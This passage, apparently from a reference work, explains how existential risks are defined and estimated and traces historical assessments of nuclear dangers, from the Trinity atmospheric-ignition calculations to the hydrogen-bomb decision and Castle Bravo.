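# How Experts and the Public Have Judged Existential Risk from New Technologies

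## What an existential risk is and how its probability is estimated

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, but scientists, officials and ordinary citizens have been judging whether new technologies pose such risks since the 1940s. They considered the atomic bomb first, then nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, particle colliders and artificial intelligence (AI). Some based their judgments on physics calculations, some guessed, and some answered opinion polls. They have disagreed a great deal, partly about the technologies and partly because they were answering different questions.

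### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Extinction risk is the risk that every human dies. The usual example is an asteroid about ten kilometres across, like the one that struck the Earth 66 million years ago. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the field, reports that a similar impact today would probably threaten extinction, although some scholars expect a few human populations to survive.

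Existential risk is broader than extinction risk because it includes futures where people survive but lose their prospects. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference entry on a website for AI safety researchers, gives the example of permanent global totalitarianism. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers human extinction a useful concept but argues that it leaves out cases that matter at least as much. The broader definition requires somebody to decide what counts as a good future. Critics whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites object that Bostrom's picture of a good future owes a lot to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits, and that most of the world might not want that future.

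A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. Nuclear war is the standard example. One team of modellers estimates that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and make harvests fail. Another team expects less soot and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

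Definitions of a global catastrophe differ in how much harm they require. One requires 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another requires the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people today. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets the first definition but falls well short of the second.

These differences change the estimates a great deal, even when the same people are answering. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated the risks to humanity over the next century. Some were experts on particular risks, and some were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. According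 to the summary *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

The experts' figure more than triples when the question changes from extinction to catastrophe, and the superforecasters' figure rises ninefold. The superforecasters gave lower probabilities than the experts on both questions, but comparing the experts' 6% for extinction with the superforecasters' 9% for catastrophe would suggest the opposite. Surveys that ask about different outcomes or end dates therefore cannot be compared directly. Neither question covers a permanent dictatorship that kills few people.

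### Why no frequency exists, and what analysts use instead

People usually estimate the probability of everyday risks by counting past cases. An insurer, for example, can estimate the risk of a house fire by dividing the number of fires by the number of houses. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody could ever count a case of it, because no one would be left to do so. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, discuss this effect, called "anthropic shadow", and point out that it biases estimates of catastrophic risk downwards.

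Even for smaller disasters, the absence of past events is weak evidence that the risk is low. Rowe and Beard give the example of an event with a probability of 0.004 a year, or once in 250 years on average. A century of data has about a 67% chance of containing no such event, and an analyst who relied on the record alone would then underestimate the risk. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to 3/*n*. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If those years are treated as 81 independent trials, the record rules out only yearly rates above about 3.7%.

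Gordon Woo, a specialist in catastrophe modelling, has argued that analysts should in some cases make up for the empty record by adding near misses, which do give a more realistic picture of the danger in air and sea travel. Rowe and Beard see a dilemma here. Leaving near misses out makes the estimate too low, but including them makes it depend on the analyst's judgement of what counts as a near miss.

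The risk from natural hazards is easier to estimate because humans have lived with them for so long. One group of researchers used the survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000. A ten-year-old technology has no comparable history, so analysts instead use physical calculation, fault trees, expert elicitation, forecasting tournaments and opinion polls.

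**Physical calculation** starts from known laws and observations and works out whether the feared event can happen at all. Physicists assessing a particle collider, for example, can point to cosmic rays, which collide at much higher energies all the time without destroying anything. Such arguments can yield extremely small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a reader should not simply adopt them. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". A safety report estimates the chance of X *given* A. The chance of X itself is

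P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's.

One in a thousand is, if anything, a low estimate of the chance that an argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. When an argument puts a risk below one in a billion, doubt about the argument can raise that estimate but can hardly lower it, because there is almost no room to go down. With ordinary probabilities, doubt could move the estimate either way.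 A second argument that is independent of the first helps, since both would then have to fail.

**Fault trees** work backwards from a disaster to the events that would have to come before it. The analyst joins these events with AND and OR gates, gives each a probability and combines the probabilities. Anthony Barrett and colleagues used the technique to estimate, with 90% confidence, that the probability of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia was between 0.001% and 7% a year. The total will be too low if the tree omits a route to disaster that nobody thought of.

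**Expert elicitation** means asking specialists for probabilities using a fixed procedure. In the Delphi method, a facilitator collects anonymous answers, circulates them with the reasons behind them, and lets everyone revise. Roger Cooke's "classical" method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, though it is hard to write test questions about existential catastrophe. One standing criticism of survey estimates is that pooling answers cancels individual errors only if the experts do not share them.

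**Forecasting tournaments** reward participants for accuracy, and sometimes for good explanations too. Karger et al. describe one that also rewarded persuasion, but the participants' forecasts had barely converged after months of debate. Superforecasters have been accurate on questions that resolve within about a year, but nobody knows how accurate they are on questions about 2100. Betting markets have a more basic problem, because a winning bet on extinction would never pay out.

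**Opinion polls**, which question a sample of the public, are good evidence of what people believe and fear, and so of what voters may tolerate, but poor evidence about the hazard itself unless the respondents know something about it.

Some published probabilities are not attempts at measurement. Rowe and Beard write that a probability can be used to predict an event, to rank priorities, or to get different groups to work together. For the last use, a figure that everyone can accept may work better than an accurate one. They report that Martin Hellman, an engineer who studied nuclear deterrence, understated the risk of nuclear war because he expected more people to take the lower figure seriously.

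### Years, centuries and averages

Some authors give a risk per year and others a risk per century. To convert, start with survival. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through a hundred years in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. The risk over the century is whatever is left:

1 − (1 − *p*)^100.

If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the risk over the century is about 9.5%. Multiplying the yearly risk by 100 gives 10%, which is close enough here, but this method greatly overstates the total when the yearly risk is larger.

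| Risk per year | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 63.4% |
| 7% | 99.9% |

The top and bottom rows are the two ends of Barrett's range for the probability of an inadvertent US–Russian war. Over a century, that range runs from one in a thousand to near certainty. Rowe and Beard conclude that such a high upper end is itself a reason to pay attention, although a policymaker might dismiss so wide a range as evidence that the experts know nothing.

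The formula assumes that the risk stays the same every year, which it may not. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year in his review of the economics of climate change. According to Rowe and Beard, he wanted the highest discount rate he could justify. A discount rate is the percentage by which economists reduce the value of future benefits for each year of delay. Stern's figure seems moderate over one century, but if it stayed constant for 10,000 years, roughly the time since people took up farming, the chance of survival would fall to about 1 in 22,000. Extending a yearly figure that far would be a mistake for anyone who thinks that humanity might pass through a dangerous period and come out safer.

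Averages need similar care. If five experts put the risk from some technology at 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, the median (the middle answer when they are put in order) is 2%, and the mean (the sum divided by five) is 2.4%. If the last expert then changes 5% to 60%, the median is still 2%, but the mean rises to 13.4%. A journalist could then truthfully write that the typical expert sees a 2% risk, that experts on average see a 13% risk, or that one expert in five puts the risk above 10%.

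Whether to use the median or the mean depends on the purpose. The median describes the middle of the profession, regardless of how extreme the outliers are. But a minister who thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to have the right probability should act on the mean, because it takes into account the one-in-five chance that the alarmed expert is correct.

### Likelihood, worry and action

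Debates about technology often shift between asking how likely a harm is, how worried a given person is about it, and what anyone should do about it. The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others.

Surveys that ask how worried people are about a technology measure a feeling rather than an estimate of the probability of disaster. Psychologists studying the dread of nuclear power found that worry depends on much besides the expected number of deaths. If 60% of the public say they are concerned about a technology, they may still think the probability of disaster is below 6%. People also sometimes assign a substantial probability to a disaster and carry on much as before.

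Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which an emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks in order to miss as few real ones as possible. A doctor can order tests for a patient with chest pain without thinking a heart attack is probable. Similarly, a scientist can call for a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a line of research, while thinking disaster quite unlikely. A scientist may also oppose a moratorium because they think it would not work, even if they don't believe the research is safe.

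The obvious objection to Price's principle is that it would forbid almost anything, provided someone described a bad enough outcome. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Price accepts the objection in general but replies that it has little bearing on AI, where serious researchers have given probabilities that are far from tiny. Even if a small probability is enough reason to take a risk seriously, it cannot settle how much to give up to reduce that risk, or which new dangers to accept. Precaution, which means restricting an activity before anyone has proved harm, can itself be harmful. ÓhÉigeartaigh records the worry that stakes as high as human extinction could be used to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule.

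### When an assessment counts as optimistic

An assessment counts as optimistic here if it put the risk lower than the evidence available at the time supported, or if it treated the absence of proven harm as proof of safety. To judge this, a historian has to establish what the assessors knew or could have found out, and whether their method justified their confidence. A claim that disaster is "impossible" is especially suspect because it ignores the chance, described by Ord and colleagues, that the argument itself is mistaken. Conversely, an assessor who put the risk higher than the evidence supported was too pessimistic, even if disaster followed.

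Past outcomes may not show which estimate of a risk is right, because a safe record can fit very different estimates for years. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure of the Space Shuttle, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk a thousand times higher, at about 1 in 100 launches. Even if the engineers were right, the Shuttle would have had an 82% chance of completing twenty launches in a row safely, as the managers' figure would also have led people to expect.

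Survival so far is some evidence that the risk is low, and its strength can be roughly calculated. Suppose that in 1945 someone thought it equally likely that the risk of nuclear war was 1% a year or 0.01% a year. After 81 years without such a war, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) lowers the probability of the 1% estimate from 50% to about 31%. That is a real change, but it does not refute the higher estimate. The inference is even less reliable for extinction, because no one would be alive to record it if it had happened.

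People's reactions to an assessment can also change the risk. Rowe and Beard note that if scientists overestimate a danger, governments and laboratories may work harder to prevent it and so make it less likely. If no catastrophe occurs, the danger may always have been small, precautions may have worked, or everyone may have been lucky. Telling these apart requires evidence beyond the outcome, which can be found in the calculations, memoranda and dissenting opinions that people wrote before they knew what would happen.

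## The atomic bomb and the first calculation of a risk to all life, 1904–1945

### Expectations before fission

The idea that people might destroy the world with atomic energy is older than the discovery of the atomic nucleus. In a 1904 lecture, Frederick Soddy, a British chemist who had studied radioactivity with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, told military engineers that all heavy matter probably stored about as much energy as radium. He said that anyone who learned to control its release "would possess a weapon by which he could destroy the Earth if he chose" (quoted in Today in Science History). Soddy knew of no way to release the energy, so he was speculating rather than assessing a risk.

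H. G. Wells put the idea into a novel, *The World Set Free* (1914), and called the weapon an "atomic bomb". Scientific American's review, *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914), traced the idea to a book that Soddy had published in 1909. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) points out that Wells also foresaw the politics. In the novel, the bombs favour the attacker so strongly that nations have to form a world government to control them.

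In September 1933 Rutherford, by then the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, said in a lecture that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to London, read about the lecture in a newspaper and was irritated. By his own account, he was crossing a street when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could set off another reaction, and a large enough lump would release energy on an industrial scale or explode. Szilard, who had read Wells's novel the year before, patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

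Rutherford was right that the reactions known in 1933 used far more energy than they yielded, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better one. He repeated the claim until his death in 1937, and Otto Hahn discovered the fission of uranium in Berlin at the end of 1938. Ord mentions some evidence that Rutherford privately suspected atomic weapons were possible and wanted to discourage people from trying to make them, which would make his public statements an even worse guide to the risk.

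After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried to persuade Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist working in New York, not to publish on chain reactions. Szilard later recalled that both believed they were being conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down an unproven possibility, and to Szilard it meant assuming that the possibility was real and taking precautions. Scientists are used to Fermi's kind of caution, which protects them from making false claims but not from a danger that turns out to be real.

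### Teller's question

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be scientific director of the American bomb project, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. They discussed a hypothetical weapon in which a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Teller asked what would happen to the air. Nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy, and if the bomb caused some to fuse, the heat might set off the nitrogen next to them and the reaction might spread around the planet. The hydrogen in seawater raised the same worry.

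Oppenheimer took the question seriously enough to travel by train to a lake house in Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, note that Compton was a good person to ask because he was the leading expert on how light scatters off electrons, which affects how fast very hot air cools. Oppenheimer and Compton agreed that the question needed more work.

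Bethe, meanwhile, worked through the calculation. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer had soon agreed. The danger had looked real because Teller's first estimate used very pessimistic assumptions. Konopinski later did the calculation in more detail at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the project designed the bomb.

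It is unclear how much of this was written down before the first test. The surviving report, LA-602, by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier one in 1943, but historians know it only from references. Bethe insisted that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test. Teller was a little less sure. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that the first test had carried more risk than a future hydrogen bomb would, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive for saying this. But by July 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the assurance at the time rested on theory.

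The test, code-named Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945. Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, was stunned by how long the flash lasted and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

### The physics of LA-602

LA-602 compares two rates. Nuclear reactions heat the air and radiation cools it. A fire can spread only if the heating is faster.

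On the heating side, the authors concentrated on collisions between two nitrogen nuclei, because nitrogen makes up most of the air and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. A typical product is a magnesium nucleus plus an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which flies off and shares its energy with the nuclei it hits. The energy gained each second, per nitrogen nucleus, is

gain = ½ × *N* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × 17.7 MeV.

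Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10^19, and *v* is the relative speed of two nuclei. The cross-section *σ* is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds at a given temperature, and the factor of one half avoids counting each collision twice. The last term is the energy released per reaction, in millions of electronvolts.

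The main unknown was the fusion cross-section, *σ*. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever there was uncertainty, which is Szilard's kind of conservatism. It set *σ* equal to the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10^−24 square centimetres), as if every pair that touched would fuse. By comparison, the measured cross-sections of nitrogen for neutrons and alpha particles peaked at only about an eighth of a barn. One version of the calculation applied the 2-barn figure at all speeds, even though electrical repulsion usually keeps slow nuclei from touching. The paper also assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV.

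Cooling begins when the hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them. The electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus, and the energy escapes because air is transparent to those X-rays. The paper calculated how hot the electrons would become by finding the temperature at which they radiated energy as fast as they received it.

The paper defines the safety factor as the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures but falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. The paper acknowledges that this is disquieting. Since the gain is proportional to *σ*, a cross-section 60% larger than the one assumed would have eliminated the margin at that temperature.

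However, no bomb could heat the air to anywhere near that temperature. The alpha particles travel about 57 metres through air, so a smaller fireball would lose them and their energy to the cold air outside. The authors estimated that heating a ball of air that size to 10 MeV would take about 1,500 tonnes of fissile material, even if every atom split and all the energy went into the air. In practice, they expected at most 1% of the energy to go into the air. The Trinity bomb fell short by a factor of about a hundred million. In a fireball that large, the escaping X-rays would also collide with hot electrons and carry away even more energy.

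The paper concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but it left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. It added that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

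Some of that work followed in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who ran the experiments, later said that nobody had told him directly why the government wanted the numbers. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than LA-602 had assumed, so the true margin of safety was wider. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, examined what it would take to ignite a planet. They found that neither the Earth's air nor its oceans could sustain a spreading detonation under any circumstances. An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as ours could, if a 20-million-megaton bomb exploded in it.

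By the standard this reference uses, the wartime assessment was not optimistic. The physicists chose assumptions that leaned towards danger, and later measurements made the risk look even smaller. Ord is more critical of the process. Secrecy ruled out outside review, so the calculation got less independent scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper, and the people who checked it badly wanted the bomb to work. He suggests the project could have asked a second team to work on the problem independently, or appointed a "red team" to make the best case for stopping. He also doubts that a handful of scientists from one country had the right to decide for everyone else whether the checking was good enough. He doubts the checking partly because the same laboratory made a serious error in 1954, when the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force.

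### The "three in a million" threshold

Many accounts of Trinity claim that the scientists calculated a probability of destroying the world and decided that it was low enough. The story comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

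Horgan's article gives the number as one in three million, nine times smaller than Buck's figure. Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, repeated Buck's version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975 as evidence that the danger had been real. Bethe replied in the same journal that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

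Bethe was right that no such calculation could have produced the figure. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no estimate of risk in LA-602, nor anything from which a reader could derive one. A safety factor of 1.6 means that losses exceed gains by 60% under stated assumptions, and it cannot be converted into a probability. When Kent asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Compton had not seen Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's, so he may have kept worrying after the people who did the calculations had stopped.

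Whether Compton said it at all is harder to settle. Kent thinks he probably did, because a man accused in print of gambling with the human race would surely have corrected the record, and Compton apparently never tried to in the about three years before his death in 1962. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* casts doubt on the interview itself, since many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Both include his remark that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

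If Compton did name a threshold, it is evidence of what risk he thought he could defend in 1959, not of how large the risk was in 1945. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths. That is few by the standards of the Second World War, but the figure leaves out everyone who would never have been born.

### Bridgman's objection

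The question came up again in early 1946, when the US Navy was preparing to explode atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, including one under water. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize later that year for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe to ask whether the explosion might ignite the sea. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he argued that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what happens "when we push far into new territory". He added that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a huge catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider.

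Bridgman did not really expect the ocean to explode. He was more afraid that people would learn how casually scientists had reasoned about the end of the world and would turn against science. Officials forwarded his letter to General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, but there is no sign that it changed the tests.

That same month, Bethe (1946) made the public case for safety in the *Bulletin*. He wrote that a bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centre of the Sun is at about 20 million. Even there, protons take millions of years to use up the available carbon, a reaction at least 10^14 times too slow to be an explosion. The Sun keeps burning only because its heat escapes so slowly, whereas a small pocket of hot water would lose its heat almost at once.

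Bethe also looked for weak points in his own argument. He thought the main danger was a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily. He allowed for the strongest one possible and still found no chain reaction. He treated the comparison with stars only as supporting evidence, because the temperatures inside them were themselves theoretical. He called a new calculation "absolutely essential" before testing any improved bomb.

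This answers Bridgman about as well as physics could. The energies involved were lower than those physicists used in the laboratory every day, so the explosion would not create the unfamiliar conditions Bridgman imagined. But Bridgman had also asked what could justify running any risk, however small, and Bethe replied that there was no risk. Someone who accepted the physics but allowed for an error in it would have needed a further argument for taking the risk. Bethe conceded that some scientists might see a remote chance that the theory was wrong, but he wrote that they would all consider atomic war an immeasurably greater danger.

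### The race with Germany

Fear of a German atomic bomb had started the work. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists who had left Nazi Germany for Britain, advised the British government that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb. They argued that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with another, so Britain should start building one at once, even if it never meant to attack with it. Frisch later explained that the idea was fairly obvious and that some German scientists had probably had it too. Albert Einstein, whose 1939 letter had alerted President Roosevelt, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

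Ord considers the fear of a German bomb reasonable on the evidence of the time. Germany had a secret programme within months of the discovery of fission, and later spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. But the Nazis had driven out many of Germany's best physicists. In 1942 those who remained doubted that they could finish a weapon in time to affect the war, and the regime gave the work a low priority. German leaders also worried about ignition. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without limit, and got no definite answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility that the earth under his rule could become a glowing star.

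The Allies knew very little of this and assumed the worst. By mid-1943, some leading American physicists feared that Germany had been running a reactor for years and could poison Allied food with radioactive waste. They began theoretical work on such poisons themselves, but stopped once they concluded that Germany was unlikely to use them.

Despite the race with Germany, the Berkeley group calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere as soon as Teller raised the question. If the danger had been real, winning the race would not have protected anyone, because an American test could have set the air on fire just as a German one could.

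Work on the bomb continued after the race with Germany was over. In November 1944 Alsos, an American intelligence mission following the Allied armies, captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project only to deter Hitler. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he is the only scientist known to have quit for that reason. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled why his colleagues had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the Trinity test.

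In June 1945, a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the government a report on what the bomb would mean after the war. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, chaired the committee, which included Szilard. The committee argued that the United States could not keep its lead through secrecy, because scientists everywhere knew the basic facts, or by buying up uranium, because the metal was too widespread. It believed a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, so it proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Without an agreement, it predicted, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and other countries would need three or four years to catch up.

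The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 without a prior demonstration of the bomb. The Soviet Union, helped by spies at Los Alamos, tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

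## Nuclear weapons in the Cold War: warnings, public fear and the arms race, 1945–1991

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than American officials had expected. Some wanted to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", a much more powerful fusion weapon that theorists had discussed at Berkeley in 1942. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American weapons programme, and in October one of its five commissioners, Lewis Strauss, proposed an effort on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb project. The AEC put the idea to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer.

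The eight members present reported on 30 October 1949. They put the chance of producing a working weapon within five years at better than even. Once designers had solved the problem of ignition, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding cheap deuterium. The committee expected a bomb carried by aircraft to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and saw no technical limit on the power of one delivered by ship. All eight opposed an all-out effort to develop the weapon, though the same report urged the AEC to produce more fissile material and develop atomic weapons for the battlefield.

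Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They argued that it was too big for any military target, so using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians. They also feared the worldwide effects of radioactivity from even a few such bombs. They hoped American restraint would set an example, and thought that if the Soviet Union built a Super anyway, the existing American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with.

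In a separate opinion, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would need no inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test from a distance.

The commissioners split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum of their views in November, later printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. They agreed on the technical facts, including that the Soviet Union could probably build the weapon in about the same time as the United States. Lilienthal thought the bomb would add nothing to American strength and would undermine the country's efforts for peace. Gordon Dean argued that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union "a potential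 monopoly". He and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to build the bomb if that failed.

The memorandum also warned that perhaps ten Supers might pollute the atmosphere "to a dangerous extent". By the commissioners' figures, ten such bombs would release roughly 15 to 150 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). Atmospheric tests released more than 400 megatons over decades, and the fallout raised cancer risks around the world but did not threaten human survival. The commissioners did not define "dangerous", so it is unclear whether their warning was too pessimistic.

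The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, told Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the question for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said, "we have no choice," according to a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson.

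Bundy thought that Truman had chosen correctly between the two options he was given, but that a third was missing. The United States could have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests, which was essentially the Fermi–Rabi idea, but nobody studied this option. Secrecy kept the number of participants small, and Truman wanted to decide before a public debate could begin. The opponents made matters worse by asking for unilateral renunciation without giving solid reasons to expect Stalin to follow the American example.

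Oppenheimer's advice later counted against him. He lost his security clearance in 1954 after a government board reviewed it. In testimony quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he told the board that the majority had opposed the programme itself, not only a crash effort. The board's chairman, Gordon Gray, wrote that anyone advising on such matters must sincerely believe that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". An adviser who concluded that a weapon was too dangerous to build could hardly meet that test.

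### Whether restraint could have worked

The Soviet Union started work on the hydrogen bomb before Truman made his decision. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996) describes this early work using closed Russian archives. Its author, German Goncharov, was a physicist at the main Soviet weapons laboratory. In March 1948, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet agent a detailed description of early American ideas. In June, the Soviet government ordered its laboratories to investigate a hydrogen bomb, nineteen months before Truman's announcement.

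However, Soviet work did speed up in response to American moves. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the project, made no new administrative decisions on the hydrogen bomb from the middle of 1949 until the day of Truman's announcement. Within four days a government committee was discussing how to advance the work, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered a one-megaton bomb, as Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates*. Holloway concludes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Truman's decision and the later American tests each made the Soviet effort more urgent. An older *Research note* in *International Security* gave more weight to domestic pressures, partly because Soviet writers did not mention Truman's decision as a stimulus. Goncharov's dates make that view harder to defend, though they cannot show what Beria would have done if Truman had decided against the bomb.

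The American tests also revealed useful information to the Soviet Union. In November 1952 the United States exploded Mike, an 80-ton apparatus with a yield above 10 megatons. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested the Sloika, or "layer cake", a 400-kiloton bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) note in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that about 80% of its energy came from fission and that its designers could not scale it up indefinitely. Soviet physicists discovered a design without that limit in March and April 1954. Goncharov writes that news of a huge American explosion on 1 March had convinced them that an effective design existed, and they identified it by elimination. They tested their own version in November 1955.

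A unilateral American renunciation would therefore probably have failed. Andrei Sakharov, who designed the Sloika, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken it for a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. His account does not settle whether an agreement not to test would also have failed. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He calculated that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, it would have had time to catch up, and its much larger stock of fission bombs would have protected it in the meantime.

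If York was right, offering Stalin a test ban would have posed little risk to the United States, even if he had refused or cheated. Nobody can know whether he would have accepted. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought no president could have survived politically if the Soviet Union had seemed to pull ahead while the United States held back.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a nuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll, code-named Castle Bravo. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had predicted five to six, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, or six to seven, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

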